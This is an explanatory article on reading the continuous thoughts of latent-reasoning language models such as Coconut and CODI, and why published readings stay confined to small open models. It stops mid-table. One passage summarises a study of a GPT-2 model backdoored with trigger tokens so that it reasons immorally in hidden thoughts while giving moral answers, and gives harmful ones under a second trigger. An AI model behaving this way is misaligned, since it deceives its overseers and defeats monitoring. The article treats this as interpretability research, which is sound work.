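# Why published readings of continuous thoughts are confined to small open models

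## What continuous thoughts are and what it means to read them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a hard problem, they usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models that do some of this work without writing it out. Between the question and the answer, these models carry a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers), called a *continuous thought*, from one step to the next. *Latent reasoning* is the broader term for any multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal vectors instead of in text.

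People who monitor models for mistakes or harmful plans rely on being able to read written reasoning steps. A continuous thought consists only of numbers, so they can't read it the same way. Several groups have therefore tried to *read* continuous thoughts, meaning to say what a given vector represents, and nearly all of them have worked on small models whose parameters anyone can download. Some of the reasons are practical, such as the price of training a large model. Others would remain even with unlimited money, because continuous thoughts are already difficult to read in the smallest models.

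### From token to hidden state and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored in a table. A stack of layers then rewrites the vector at every position, with each layer also drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The top layer's output at the latest position is the hidden state, hₜ. The output layer multiplies hₜ by a matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, softmax(W hₜ). The model picks one token, looks up its embedding, and starts again at the next position.

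A model has a fixed number of layers (twelve in the smallest GPT-2), so it can perform only a limited number of dependent operations in a single pass. It can get around this limit by writing a token. A result that exists only at the top layer becomes a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next position, where all the layers can work on it again. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, describe this as an increase in "effective depth", meaning that the longest path through the network grows with every token written.

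In ordinary text generation, a model must reduce its hidden state to one token before feeding it back to the first layer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, points out that if the hidden state held several plausible next steps, choosing a token discards all but one of them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state with 2,560 numbers at about 41,000 bits. Both figures are upper limits, and a model may use very little of the hidden state's capacity.

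### The recurrence

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took out the choice of a word. Their method, Coconut, feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input, in the slot where an embedding would normally go. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the general form as two equations:

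hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is the whole transformer, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the vectors fed back so far. The function g converts a hidden state into the next vector to feed back. Coconut leaves the hidden state unchanged, while CODI, the other standard method, passes it through a small two-layer network trained along with the rest of the model.

An arithmetic problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrates the mechanism. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the question is how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent mode, and computes h₀ = F(x). Instead of picking a word, as an ordinary model would, it computes e₁ = g(h₀) and puts e₁ in the next input slot. All the layers then run again over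 the question and e₁ to give h₁ = F(x, e₁), from which the model computes e₂ = g(h₁). During this second run, anything e₁ holds about the crosswords is available to the bottom layer, just as a written "30" would be. After a preset number of rounds, here six, a closing marker switches the model back to writing and it gives its answer.

Both methods use written solutions during training, but Coconut's training objective scores only the text that comes after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective does not reward a thought for resembling the sentence it replaced. A continuous thought therefore need not correspond to any phrase, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

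### Neighbours that share the name

Other things go by similar names, and mixing them up changes the answer to how large a model anyone has read.

A *looped model*, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times for each token. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer. Zhu and colleagues call it vertical recurrence because the state travels from the top of a block of layers back to the bottom without moving to a new position. When the loops end, the model writes a token as usual. A continuous thought instead passes from one position to the next, with no token written in between. The two kinds of model also tend to be trained differently. According to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026), looped models learn from ordinary next-word prediction without worked solutions, while Coconut and CODI learn from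 written chains of thought. A finding about one kind is therefore weak evidence about the other. The literature often blurs the distinction. For example, *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) lists the looped model Huginn among continuous thought architectures. Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and LOTUS are continuous thought methods, the last two for training larger models. Huginn, Ouro, LoopCoder and Loopie are looped models, as reportedly is OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra.

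A second related method uses a weighted mixture of word embeddings. In a technique called Soft Thinking, the model computes its usual probabilities p₁, p₂, … over the vocabulary and feeds back the average embedding, Σ pₖeₖ, where eₖ is here the embedding of token k. This needs no training and works on any model whose embeddings are accessible. The mixture is also readable as it stands, because the weights show which words went in and in what proportion. Such work is not limited to models of a few billion parameters. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined these mixtures inside QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion.

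*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent space" for the hidden states of language models generally, which include the ordinary activations of any transformer. In that sense, every chatbot computes in latent space. Later positions can use results stored at earlier ones without any word passing between them, but this information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. In an ordinary transformer, information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a chosen token, and continuous thoughts provide another route. Researchers have read ordinary activations in models far larger than any discussed here.

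### Four tools

The *logit lens* multiplies an internal vector h by the model's output matrix W and lists the tokens with the highest probability in softmax(W h). Researchers first used it on vectors from middle layers, to see how a prediction develops. With continuous thoughts, they mostly apply it to the final hidden state, which the model would have turned into a word if it had been writing text. The method suits GPT-2 well because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and output, so each score measures how closely the thought aligns with a token's embedding.

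The top tokens that the logit lens gives for Carmen's puzzles look encouraging. In a GPT-2 model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained with Coconut, the first thought has the tokens 3 and 10 ranked just below a formatting marker, and the second has 30 at the top. The fourth has 5 and 8, again just below a marker, and the fifth has 40. After the model takes in the sixth thought, the top token is 70. The third thought is harder to interpret because its top three tokens are an end-of-text marker, a scrap of formatting and the word "whereas". The logit lens can show only what lines up with single tokens, so the third thought might represent an instruction such as "now multiply these", or it might represent nothing.

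A *tuned lens* corrects for the fact that a layer may store information in a different form from the one the output layer takes as input. For each layer, the researcher fits a matrix A and an offset b so that softmax(W(Ah + b)) comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction, then applies that correction when reading vectors. Ordinary text provides a final prediction to fit to, but the model has never had to predict a word at a latent position, so a correction fitted on text may not suit continuous thoughts. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a related tool, a linear map from a small group of continuous thoughts to a model's hidden state at the end of the matching written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1, by 0.61 over the unmapped vectors.

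A *linear probe* is a classifier that estimates whether a vector belongs to a given class. The researcher collects many vectors with known labels and fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·z + b) gives the probability that vector z belongs to the class. Ramjee, for example, trained a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters with two trigger tokens. The first made the model reason immorally in its continuous thoughts but still give moral answers. When the second was also present, the model gave harmful answers. He fitted a probe to distinguish moral from immoral reasoning on cases where the answers differed, then tested it on cases where nearly all the answers were moral either way. The probe was right 89.4 percent of the time on the first of six thoughts and 58.3 percent on the sixth, where chance is 50 percent. Because a probe needs labels, it can detect only properties that researchers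 have chosen to look for. It also detects information in a vector whether or not the model uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. It compares three runs. The clean run answers one question, and the corrupted run answers another question with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one vector with the corresponding vector from the clean run. If the clean answer returns, the vector carried information that affects the answer. Aswal and colleagues score the recovery as 1 − Dₚ/D꜀, where Dₚ and D꜀ measure how far the output probabilities of the patched and corrupted runs are from those of the clean run. A score of 1 means full recovery, 0 means the patch brought the output no closer to the clean run, and a negative score means the patch moved it further away.

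### Decoding, recovering, changing the answer

These tools support claims of quite different strength, and papers that report "interpretable" thoughts may mean any of them.

The weakest result is that a relevant word can be decoded from a thought. Finding 30 in the second vector is some evidence of arithmetic. Finding 3 and 10 in the first is weaker evidence, because both numbers appear in the question and the vector could simply repeat them.

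Recovering a whole sequence of steps is harder. Dilgren and Wiegreffe start from a gold trace, the known correct solution, and search backwards from the answer. If the trace computes 70 from 30 and 40, and 40 from 5 and 8, they look for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors, then for 5 and 8 among those of still earlier vectors. They continue until the trace is complete or the search fails. An ordered match is much less likely to occur by chance, but it does not show whether the model got its answer from those vectors or in some other way.

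To settle that, someone has to change the vector and see whether the answer changes *as the reading predicts*. Ouali and colleagues do this with twin questions that differ in one number. In the twin of Carmen's question, she solves 6 crosswords and her total is 100 minutes, so putting the twin's thoughts into the original run should turn 70 into 100. When they swapped written chains of thought this way, the answer changed to the twin's on 97 percent of pairs, compared with 32 percent for CODI's thoughts and 7 percent for Coconut's. The test needs the prediction because injecting noise may also ruin an answer, which shows that the model was using the slot but not what was in it.

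Null results also need careful interpretation. The model has access to the original question throughout, so a thought may be full of information that the model never needs, as *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) points out for models that reason over images. Aswal and colleagues add that networks often contain several circuits that can produce the same answer. If removing the thoughts leaves the answer unchanged, the model can do without them, but it may still have used them when they were present.

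### The claim, stated narrowly

As of December 2026, published work that decodes reasoning steps from the continuous thoughts of text-only language models comes almost entirely from small open-weight models. Small here means up to about four billion parameters. Open-weight means that outsiders can download the parameters, and can therefore record and alter the internal vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, as did Aswal and colleagues. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied both mixtures and trained continuous thoughts, and for the latter they used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

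The qualifier "decodes reasoning steps" is needed because researchers have run causal tests on larger models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of seven to eight billion parameters with Coconut and swapped the thoughts between unrelated questions. In Llama 3 8B, the swap changed accuracy from 60.9 to 61.0 percent, whereas swapping written reasoning cut it from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. These results are evidence about whether the thoughts affect the answer, but they don't show what the thoughts contain.

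"Text-only" excludes models that also take images. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested fed-back vectors in four such systems of three and seven billion parameters. For each system and benchmark, replacing the vectors with at least one kind of meaningless substitute left accuracy within two points of the original. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read the vectors' content in one case. They gave a model only the latent vectors and asked 30 questions about the image region the vectors should have described. The model did worse than guessing from the question text.

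Chang and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample to a ceiling at four billion parameters. They steered Coconut and CODI thoughts in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, partly with their map from thoughts to written steps, and accuracy on arithmetic benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. These small gains suggest that the map picks up something real in the larger models, but they fall well short of a step-by-step account of what any one thought contains.

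Five barriers could explain why published readings cover only small open models. There may be few larger models to read, because groups that want to study continuous thoughts generally have to train their own. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, for example, fine-tuned eleven of their twelve models themselves. Training may also be unstable, and Ouali and colleagues note that Coconut already becomes unstable beyond two thoughts per reasoning step. Training may take too much compute, since each thought depends on the one before and an example with n thoughts therefore needs n + 1 sequential passes through the network. Outsiders can't access the vectors of commercial models because the weights are closed. Finally, the reading methods themselves may be the obstacle, if their results are already hard to interpret in a 124-million-parameter model.

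## Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B: the standard experiments

Most published readings of continuous thoughts come from two training methods, Coconut and CODI, applied to two base models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B (about 1.2 billion). Researchers mostly test these models on school arithmetic. Both methods start from written solutions and train the model to do without them, which is a big part of why researchers can find words in the resulting vectors.

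### How Coconut takes the written steps away

To train a Coconut model, Hao and colleagues first fine-tune the base model to write out its reasoning, using problems with complete written solutions. At each later stage, they replace the first remaining written step with c continuous thoughts, so by stage k the examples have lost their first k steps and gained k × c thoughts. For arithmetic, c is 2.

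In the previous section's example of Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, the model would first learn to write 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 and then the answer. At stage one, it produces two thoughts and writes everything from 5 × 8 = 40 onwards. At stage two, it produces four thoughts and writes everything from 30 + 40 = 70 onwards. At stage three, it produces six thoughts and writes only the answer. One more stage removes any written steps that remain in longer solutions without adding thoughts, so a five-step problem gets the same six thoughts as Carmen's three-step one.

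At stage one, the step that produced the 30 is removed, but the model still has to write 30 + 40 = 70. It can work out 30 from the question or carry it forward in the two thoughts. Training scores only the remaining text, so either method works if the sum is right.

Hao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 without the schedule, going directly to the last stage. It solved 14.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 34.1 percent with the schedule and 16.5 percent for a model trained only on questions and answers. When they kept the schedule but filled the slots with a fixed "pause" token, accuracy was 24.1 percent. So the recurrence helps, but GPT-2 didn't learn to use it without first training on written steps.

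### How CODI distils a written chain into six thoughts

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that Coconut's many stages make a model forget what it learned in earlier ones. CODI has a single stage, in which one network learns two tasks side by side. As the teacher, it learns to write the solution and the answer. As the student, it reads the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then gives the answer. The full training loss is

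L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(distillation)

The first two terms are the usual penalties for predicting the wrong text. The third compares teacher and student at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer itself:

L(distillation) = (1/M) Σ |h(teacher, l) − h(student, l)|

The sum runs over the M layers of the network, and h is the hidden state at the colon in layer l. This term adjusts only the student's side. The idea is that a written solution shifts the hidden state at the colon, and a student that reproduces the shift gets the benefit the solution would have provided. Without this term, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7 to 24.5 percent.

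No loss term compares a thought with a written step. The thoughts let the student do extra computation before it reaches the colon. Shen and colleagues also leave the last step out of the teacher's solution, so for the Carmen problem it includes 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40 but not the sum. If the sum were included, the teacher could copy 70 to the colon, and the student would be learning to match a copied answer. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy to 31.7 percent. Anyone reading a CODI model's thoughts on this problem should therefore expect to find 30 and 40, with the addition left for the end.

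### Why nearly everyone uses the same models

Training these models takes little compute. Shen and colleagues trained CODI on GPT-2 in about 36 hours and on Llama 3.2 1B in about 48, each time on one A100, a standard data-centre processor. The code for both CODI and Coconut is public, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe give as one reason for choosing these methods, along with their close resemblance to models that write out their reasoning. Some trained CODI models can also be downloaded. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the official CODI checkpoints for GPT-2 and Llama. They had to train their own CODI model for Qwen3-4B, the largest base model in their study, and all of their Coconut models.

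The arithmetic data matter at least as much. GSM8k-Aug is a set of about 385,000 school problems, created when GPT-4 was used to extend an older collection. Its solutions are bare equations, which supply the written steps that both methods need for training and later serve as gold traces. To test whether a vector holds an intermediate result, a researcher must first know the correct value, and GSM8k-Aug provides these values for every problem.

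### Twelve models, twice over

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the most thorough study of this set-up. They compared four kinds of model: one that answers at once, one that writes out its steps, one trained with Coconut and one trained with CODI. They count twelve models, one of each kind for each of three datasets, but there is a version of each for both base models, so there are 24 in all. They trained all of these themselves except CODI on GPT-2 for arithmetic, for which they used the released checkpoint.

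The three datasets were GSM8k-Aug, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The last two consist of logic puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle lists facts such as "every lorpus is a wumpus" and asks whether some individual belongs to a given category. Answering takes three to six steps. ProsQA has more chains of facts that don't lead to the answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

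| Base model | How it reasons | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Answers at once | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2 small | Written steps | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 small | Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 small | CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Answers at once | 30.1 | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written steps | 59.4 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 35.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
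| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 56.0 | 93.6 | 99.0 |

On arithmetic, CODI comes close to written reasoning with both base models. Coconut trails it by 8.5 points on GPT-2 and by almost 24 on Llama. Shen and colleagues had reported 45.3 percent for Coconut on Llama, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the difference to training settings. On ProsQA, both methods beat written reasoning. Taken at face value, the table suggests that continuous thoughts are most useful for logic puzzles.

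### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the models' answers depended on their thoughts. They inserted the closing marker after zero, one, two or more thoughts, forced the model to answer, and compared that answer with the one it gave after all six. Their stricter measure is the earliest point after which the answer no longer changes, as a share of the full reasoning.

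On the two logic datasets, none of the latent models needed more than 4 percent of its thoughts on average before the answer settled, which is about a quarter of one thought. Models that wrote out their steps needed between 47 and 98 percent of them. For arithmetic on GPT-2, the answer settled after 69 percent of the thoughts for Coconut and 54 percent for CODI. On Llama, the figures were 23 and 38 percent.

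A second test gave consistent results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought at the same position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic, it dropped by 25 to 31.5 points in three of the models, but by only 5.8 points for Coconut on Llama.

The high scores on logic puzzles must therefore come from somewhere else, most likely training. Coconut and CODI models see written solutions during training, unlike the comparison model that answers at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended a fairer comparison that Cywiński and colleagues had devised in an earlier study of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each model to answer at once, write out its steps or use continuous thoughts, depending on a control token. With this training, answering at once did as well as Coconut on the logic puzzles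 and came within 0.4 points of CODI.

The thoughts added little on arithmetic either. In these three-way models, they raised accuracy over an immediate answer by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and by 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, and lowered it slightly in the other two. Cywiński and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama, from 36.7 to 41.6 percent. Shen and colleagues' separately trained models differed by 24.7 points. The small gains don't contradict the averaging test, because a model that has also been trained to answer directly can do nearly as well without the thoughts, whereas a model trained only to answer after six thoughts does badly when they lose their content.

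The result undercuts a well-known reading. On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues made a Coconut model switch to writing after one or two thoughts and looked at the probability it gave to each category it might name next. In their example, "lempus" was the most likely after one thought, at 0.33, but after two it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several routes open and drops the bad ones later. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that a model doesn't need such a search if it gives the same answer with no thoughts. They also found that moving to the category with the most onward links at each fork solves every PrOntoQA problem. A model can find that category by counting how often the puzzle mentions each one. They did the rest of their readings on arithmetic only, since there is little point in interpreting thoughts that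 don't affect the answer.

Llama's thoughts also matter less than GPT-2's on arithmetic. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they set one thought at a time to zero. Stronger base models changed their answers much less often, although some positions still mattered more than others. Three base models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, researchers will find less in the thoughts of larger models on problems of this kind, because those models can do more of the computation while reading the question.

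### Finding the gold trace in Carmen's problem

Shen and colleagues had already decoded CODI's thoughts when they introduced the method. They took problems that CODI on GPT-2 got right and looked for the intermediate results among the five top-ranked tokens of its thoughts. These matched the reference solution 97.1 percent of the time for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9 percent for two and 75.0 percent for three. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automatically searched 1,194 test problems for the numbers that went into each step as well, in a workable order.

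The search succeeds on Carmen's problem. Working back from 70, it finds 40 in the fifth thought and the numbers that produce it in the fourth; it finds 30 in the second thought and the numbers that produce it in the first. The 30 appears again in the sixth thought, in second place, just before the model arrives at 70. The search doesn't need this repeat. It would make sense if the model were retrieving the earlier result for the addition, though the logit lens can't show that it was.

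For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the original gold trace in 54 percent of correctly answered problems. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and accepting known alternatives raised the figure to 65 percent. It rose to 93 percent when Dilgren and Wiegreffe also let the search take numbers straight from the question. Under that rule, the search only has to find 30 and 40 in the thoughts for Carmen's problem, because 10, 3, 5 and 8 are in the question.

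For the other three models, the search depends heavily on this allowance, succeeding in 65 to 71 percent of correct answers with it and 8 to 17 percent without it. The 65 percent is the low end of the study's headline range of 65 to 93 percent. These models generally keep the results of steps but not the numbers used to compute them. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, at $5 for every 4 yogurts. CODI on GPT-2 shows 60 in its first thought and 15 in its third, but none of the four numbers from the question.

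"Recovering the gold trace" can thus mean rather little. In a two-step problem, it may require finding only one number, since the search takes the other numbers from the question and the last result is the answer. The thoughts also rarely show operators such as + or ×, so the researcher fills those in from the known solution. Still, gold traces turn up more often than chance would explain. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five traces taken from other problems of the same length, even the best of the five turned up only 2 to 8 percent of the time.

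Success also falls quickly as problems get longer. When numbers from the question are allowed, the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 drops from 99 percent at two steps to 38 percent at five, and the rate for CODI on GPT-2 drops from 85 to 20 percent. Some of the failures are due to the search method. In a problem about 122 crabs, the gold solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46. The model appears to have added all three at once, so it never produced the 76 that the search required. In another problem, the model seems to have stored 30 percent as 30, while the gold trace has 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

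A further limit is that the search also found a gold trace in 24 to 36 percent of wrong answers. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The right steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 has 40 at the top of its second thought but then answers 140, apparently because it added instead of subtracting, with 60 in sixth place. Without already knowing the solution, a reader can't tell from the search whether the model followed the correct trace or made this mistake.

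### Checking a trace without knowing the solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, does not use the gold trace. It treats the top-ranked whole number in each thought as the result of some step and lists every way to produce that number by basic arithmetic from earlier results, numbers in the question and numbers decoded just before. To choose between these candidate calculations, it changes a number in the question and runs the model again. If a candidate is right, the decoded result should change to match that calculation with the new number.

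Their worked example uses CODI on Llama. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals ever given out, and the question asks for the total. The third thought has 17 as its top number, which could come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the 22 to 23 doesn't distinguish the two calculations, because both then give 18, and 18 appears. When the 5 becomes 6, the first gives 16 and the second gives 18, and the model produces 16. When the 10 becomes 20, the second gives 7, but the thought still shows 17. The method therefore selects 22 − 5. It then identifies 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

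Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran three such checks per step on 460 problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining verified a complete trace in 93 percent of correct answers if each step had to pass one check, 84 percent if it had to pass two, and 67 percent if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so the lack of a verified trace could help flag suspect answers.

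Moving from GPT-2 to Llama changed the rate by no more than 8 points for CODI, but cut it by as much as 49 points for Coconut. The CODI results suggest that a roughly tenfold increase in size does not necessarily make thoughts harder to read. Coconut on Llama lost only 5.8 points when average thoughts replaced its own, so the logit lens may have found so little there because the model hardly used its thoughts, rather than because it stored its steps in an unreadable form.

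Forward chaining is stronger evidence than a decoded word, but it is not a causal test. It changes the question, which can alter both the thought and the answer without one causing the other. Dilgren and Wiegreffe state that they don't claim the model uses the traces they find. Aswal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, among others who studied the same small models, dispute what such patterns show.

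Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe some causal evidence from Cywiński and colleagues, who applied the logit lens to CODI on Llama 3.2 1B while it solved three-step problems. The first intermediate result appeared in the third thought and the second in the fifth, and activation patching confirmed that the model needed these stored results to perform well. The positions match those in the problem about Ali's medals, where 17 and 39 appear in the third and fifth thoughts. Forward chaining relies on this regularity, because it assumes that each thought still does the same step after a number in the question has changed. The positions don't carry over to other models, though. In Carmen's problem, Coconut on GPT-2 has its results in the second and fifth thoughts.

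### Longer chains in a model built for the purpose

School problems vary in wording and difficulty as well as in length, so they can't show clearly why longer chains are harder to read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which only the length changes. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The first state is s₁ = x₁, and each later state is

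sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. Given 6, 9 and 4, the model must compute 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. This is a two-hop problem with one intermediate state, s₂ = 5. Liang and Pan trained a CODI model with just three layers on it. It has the same design as GPT-2 but is much smaller.

On two-hop problems, the intermediate state, s₂, was easy to read. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six thoughts, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The last input, x₃, was missing from the thoughts. Attention patterns suggested that the model passed x₃ directly to the answer position and combined it with s₂ there.

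Patching supported this, but it also showed that the later thoughts held a correct intermediate result that no longer affected the answer. Liang and Pan corrupted x₂, which spoils s₂, and then restored vectors from the clean run one position at a time. Restoring the marker that opens latent mode recovered every correct answer. In the layers where patching worked best, restoring the first thought recovered about 80 percent and restoring the second about 70 percent. Restoring any of the later thoughts recovered none, even though s₂ was readable in all six thoughts. A reader with only the logit lens or a probe could not have told the later thoughts apart from the ones that affected the answer.

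Problems with three hops have two intermediate states. Both appeared in the thoughts in most training runs, though in some runs only the later one did. From four to 31 hops, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, could be read from the thoughts. Too few thoughts does not seem to be the cause, because Liang and Pan tried between 1 and 20 of them on the longest problems without getting a fuller sequence.

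Their explanation is that multiplying modulo 50 by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different states. Multiplying by 10, for example, sends the 50 possible states to only five (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and a long chain usually contains such a step close to the end. A model can then often do well by tracking only the last few steps. If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no input merges any states, and every step affects the answer. With 41, CODI's accuracy was 8.7 percent, compared with 44.0 percent with 50, and its intermediate states could no longer be read. A model trained to write out its steps scored 100 percent with both.

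In this tiny model, readable steps appeared when the problem was short or when most of its history could be discarded. The decline beyond three hops resembles what Dilgren and Wiegreffe found for arithmetic problems of more than three steps. Neither result involves a large model, so scale can't be the cause of the decline.

When Liang and Pan removed the distillation term from the training objective, the late states remained readable, but the readable states disappeared once they also removed the teacher's written steps. The readable pattern therefore depended on the model learning to write the steps out at the same time.

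### What the researchers say about larger models

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the thoughts of Coconut and CODI may be readable only because both methods learn from gold traces. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, might be much less likely to store its steps as words or numbers, and the logit lens could then fail on it.

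Hao and colleagues also trained larger Coconut models, using one thought per step. On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 26.0 percent with immediate answers to 31.7 percent with Coconut. On Llama 3 8B it rose only from 42.2 to 43.6 percent, while GPT-2 had gained more than 17 points with two thoughts per step. They suggest that switching larger models to latent reasoning is harder because these models have had so much training on language. Shen and colleagues see a problem with longer chains, because the training signal for the first of six thoughts already has to travel back through all the later ones, and problems that need more thoughts would lengthen that path.

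The thoughts may also contain more than anyone has decoded. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the kind of numbers they had read from CODI's thoughts, such as "20, 7, 27", before answering. It reached 34.0 percent accuracy, or 35.7 percent when it also wrote the operators, while CODI reached 43.7 percent. Either the thoughts hold useful information that the logit lens misses, or CODI's training helps in ways that don't depend on the thoughts. In both cases, the decoded numbers don't fully explain how the model got its answer, even at 124 million parameters.

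### What a general-purpose model would lack

These readings work under unusually favourable conditions. The problems take a handful of steps, the number of thoughts is fixed, the answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, and researchers already know the steps. Forward chaining doesn't require knowing the steps, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe list other conditions it does require. Each step must follow from its inputs by one of a few known operations, and each input and result must be a single token. Every step must trace back to something in the question that the researcher can change, so a step can't rest entirely on facts the model remembers. The values must also differ from one another, which rules out most logic puzzles, whose steps may produce only "true" or "false".

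A general-purpose model could keep the fixed number of thoughts, though it would waste some of them on easy questions. Hao and colleagues found that letting a classifier decide when to stop works about equally well. Adding thoughts for harder questions is more difficult. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that with both Coconut and CODI, training becomes unstable as thoughts are added, and that the vectors become more similar to one another.

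It would not meet the other three conditions on most tasks people give it. Someone who asks a model to find a fault in a program or compare two contracts wants an answer many sentences long, so a backward search has no single token to start from. The reasoning may take dozens of steps, and an intermediate conclusion such as "this clause overrides the earlier one" doesn't fit into one token. Many different sequences of steps could lead to a good answer, so there is no gold trace to score a reading against and no short list of operations to build candidates from.

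Money and access would not create these conditions. A much larger latent model could probably answer the question about Carmen's puzzles without using its thoughts. Even if researchers found 30 and 40 in those thoughts, they would learn little about what the thoughts contain when the model works on a contract.

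## Control experiments on the same small models: when a decoded pattern explains nothing

Aswal and colleagues give strong reasons to doubt the readings from GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, so reading larger models may take more than training some. They looked for the two best-known patterns, a search through a logic puzzle and a running record of arithmetic results, in models that lack the mechanism thought to produce them, and found both.

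### The same patterns without the recurrence

Aswal and colleagues' main control is a Coconut model without the recurrence. It has the same slots between question and answer and goes through the same training stages. Coconut fills each slot with the previous hidden state, while this *pause model* uses a learned vector that is the same for every problem. Each slot can still draw on the question and earlier slots, so the model gets extra computation, but it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Hao and colleagues had compared only the accuracy of such a model with Coconut's. Aswal and colleagues also compared what the logit lens finds in the slots.

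A second control keeps the recurrence but changes the schedule so that the model trains on examples from another stage 30 percent of the time. Other controls insert thought slots into models trained without them, both the original base models and models fine-tuned to write out their steps.

To look for search, they repeated Hao and colleagues' early-switching experiment across the ProsQA test set. The category that Coconut on GPT-2 favoured next led towards the answer in 63.8 percent of puzzles with no thoughts and 92.9 percent after four. For the pause model, the figure rose from 65.1 to 97.3 percent. With the disturbed schedule it fell from 90.7 to 70.9 percent, although that model has the recurrence. So on GPT-2 the pattern follows the training schedule. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that Coconut models train on thoughts followed by written steps until the last stage, which would explain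 why they can produce a sensible next step when made to write one.

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues measured how often the logit lens found a correct intermediate result in a slot. The table shows that rate, averaged over all slots, alongside each model's accuracy with and without its thoughts, all as percentages.

| Base model | Training | Correct result in a slot | Accuracy | Accuracy, thoughts removed |
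|---|---|---|---|---|
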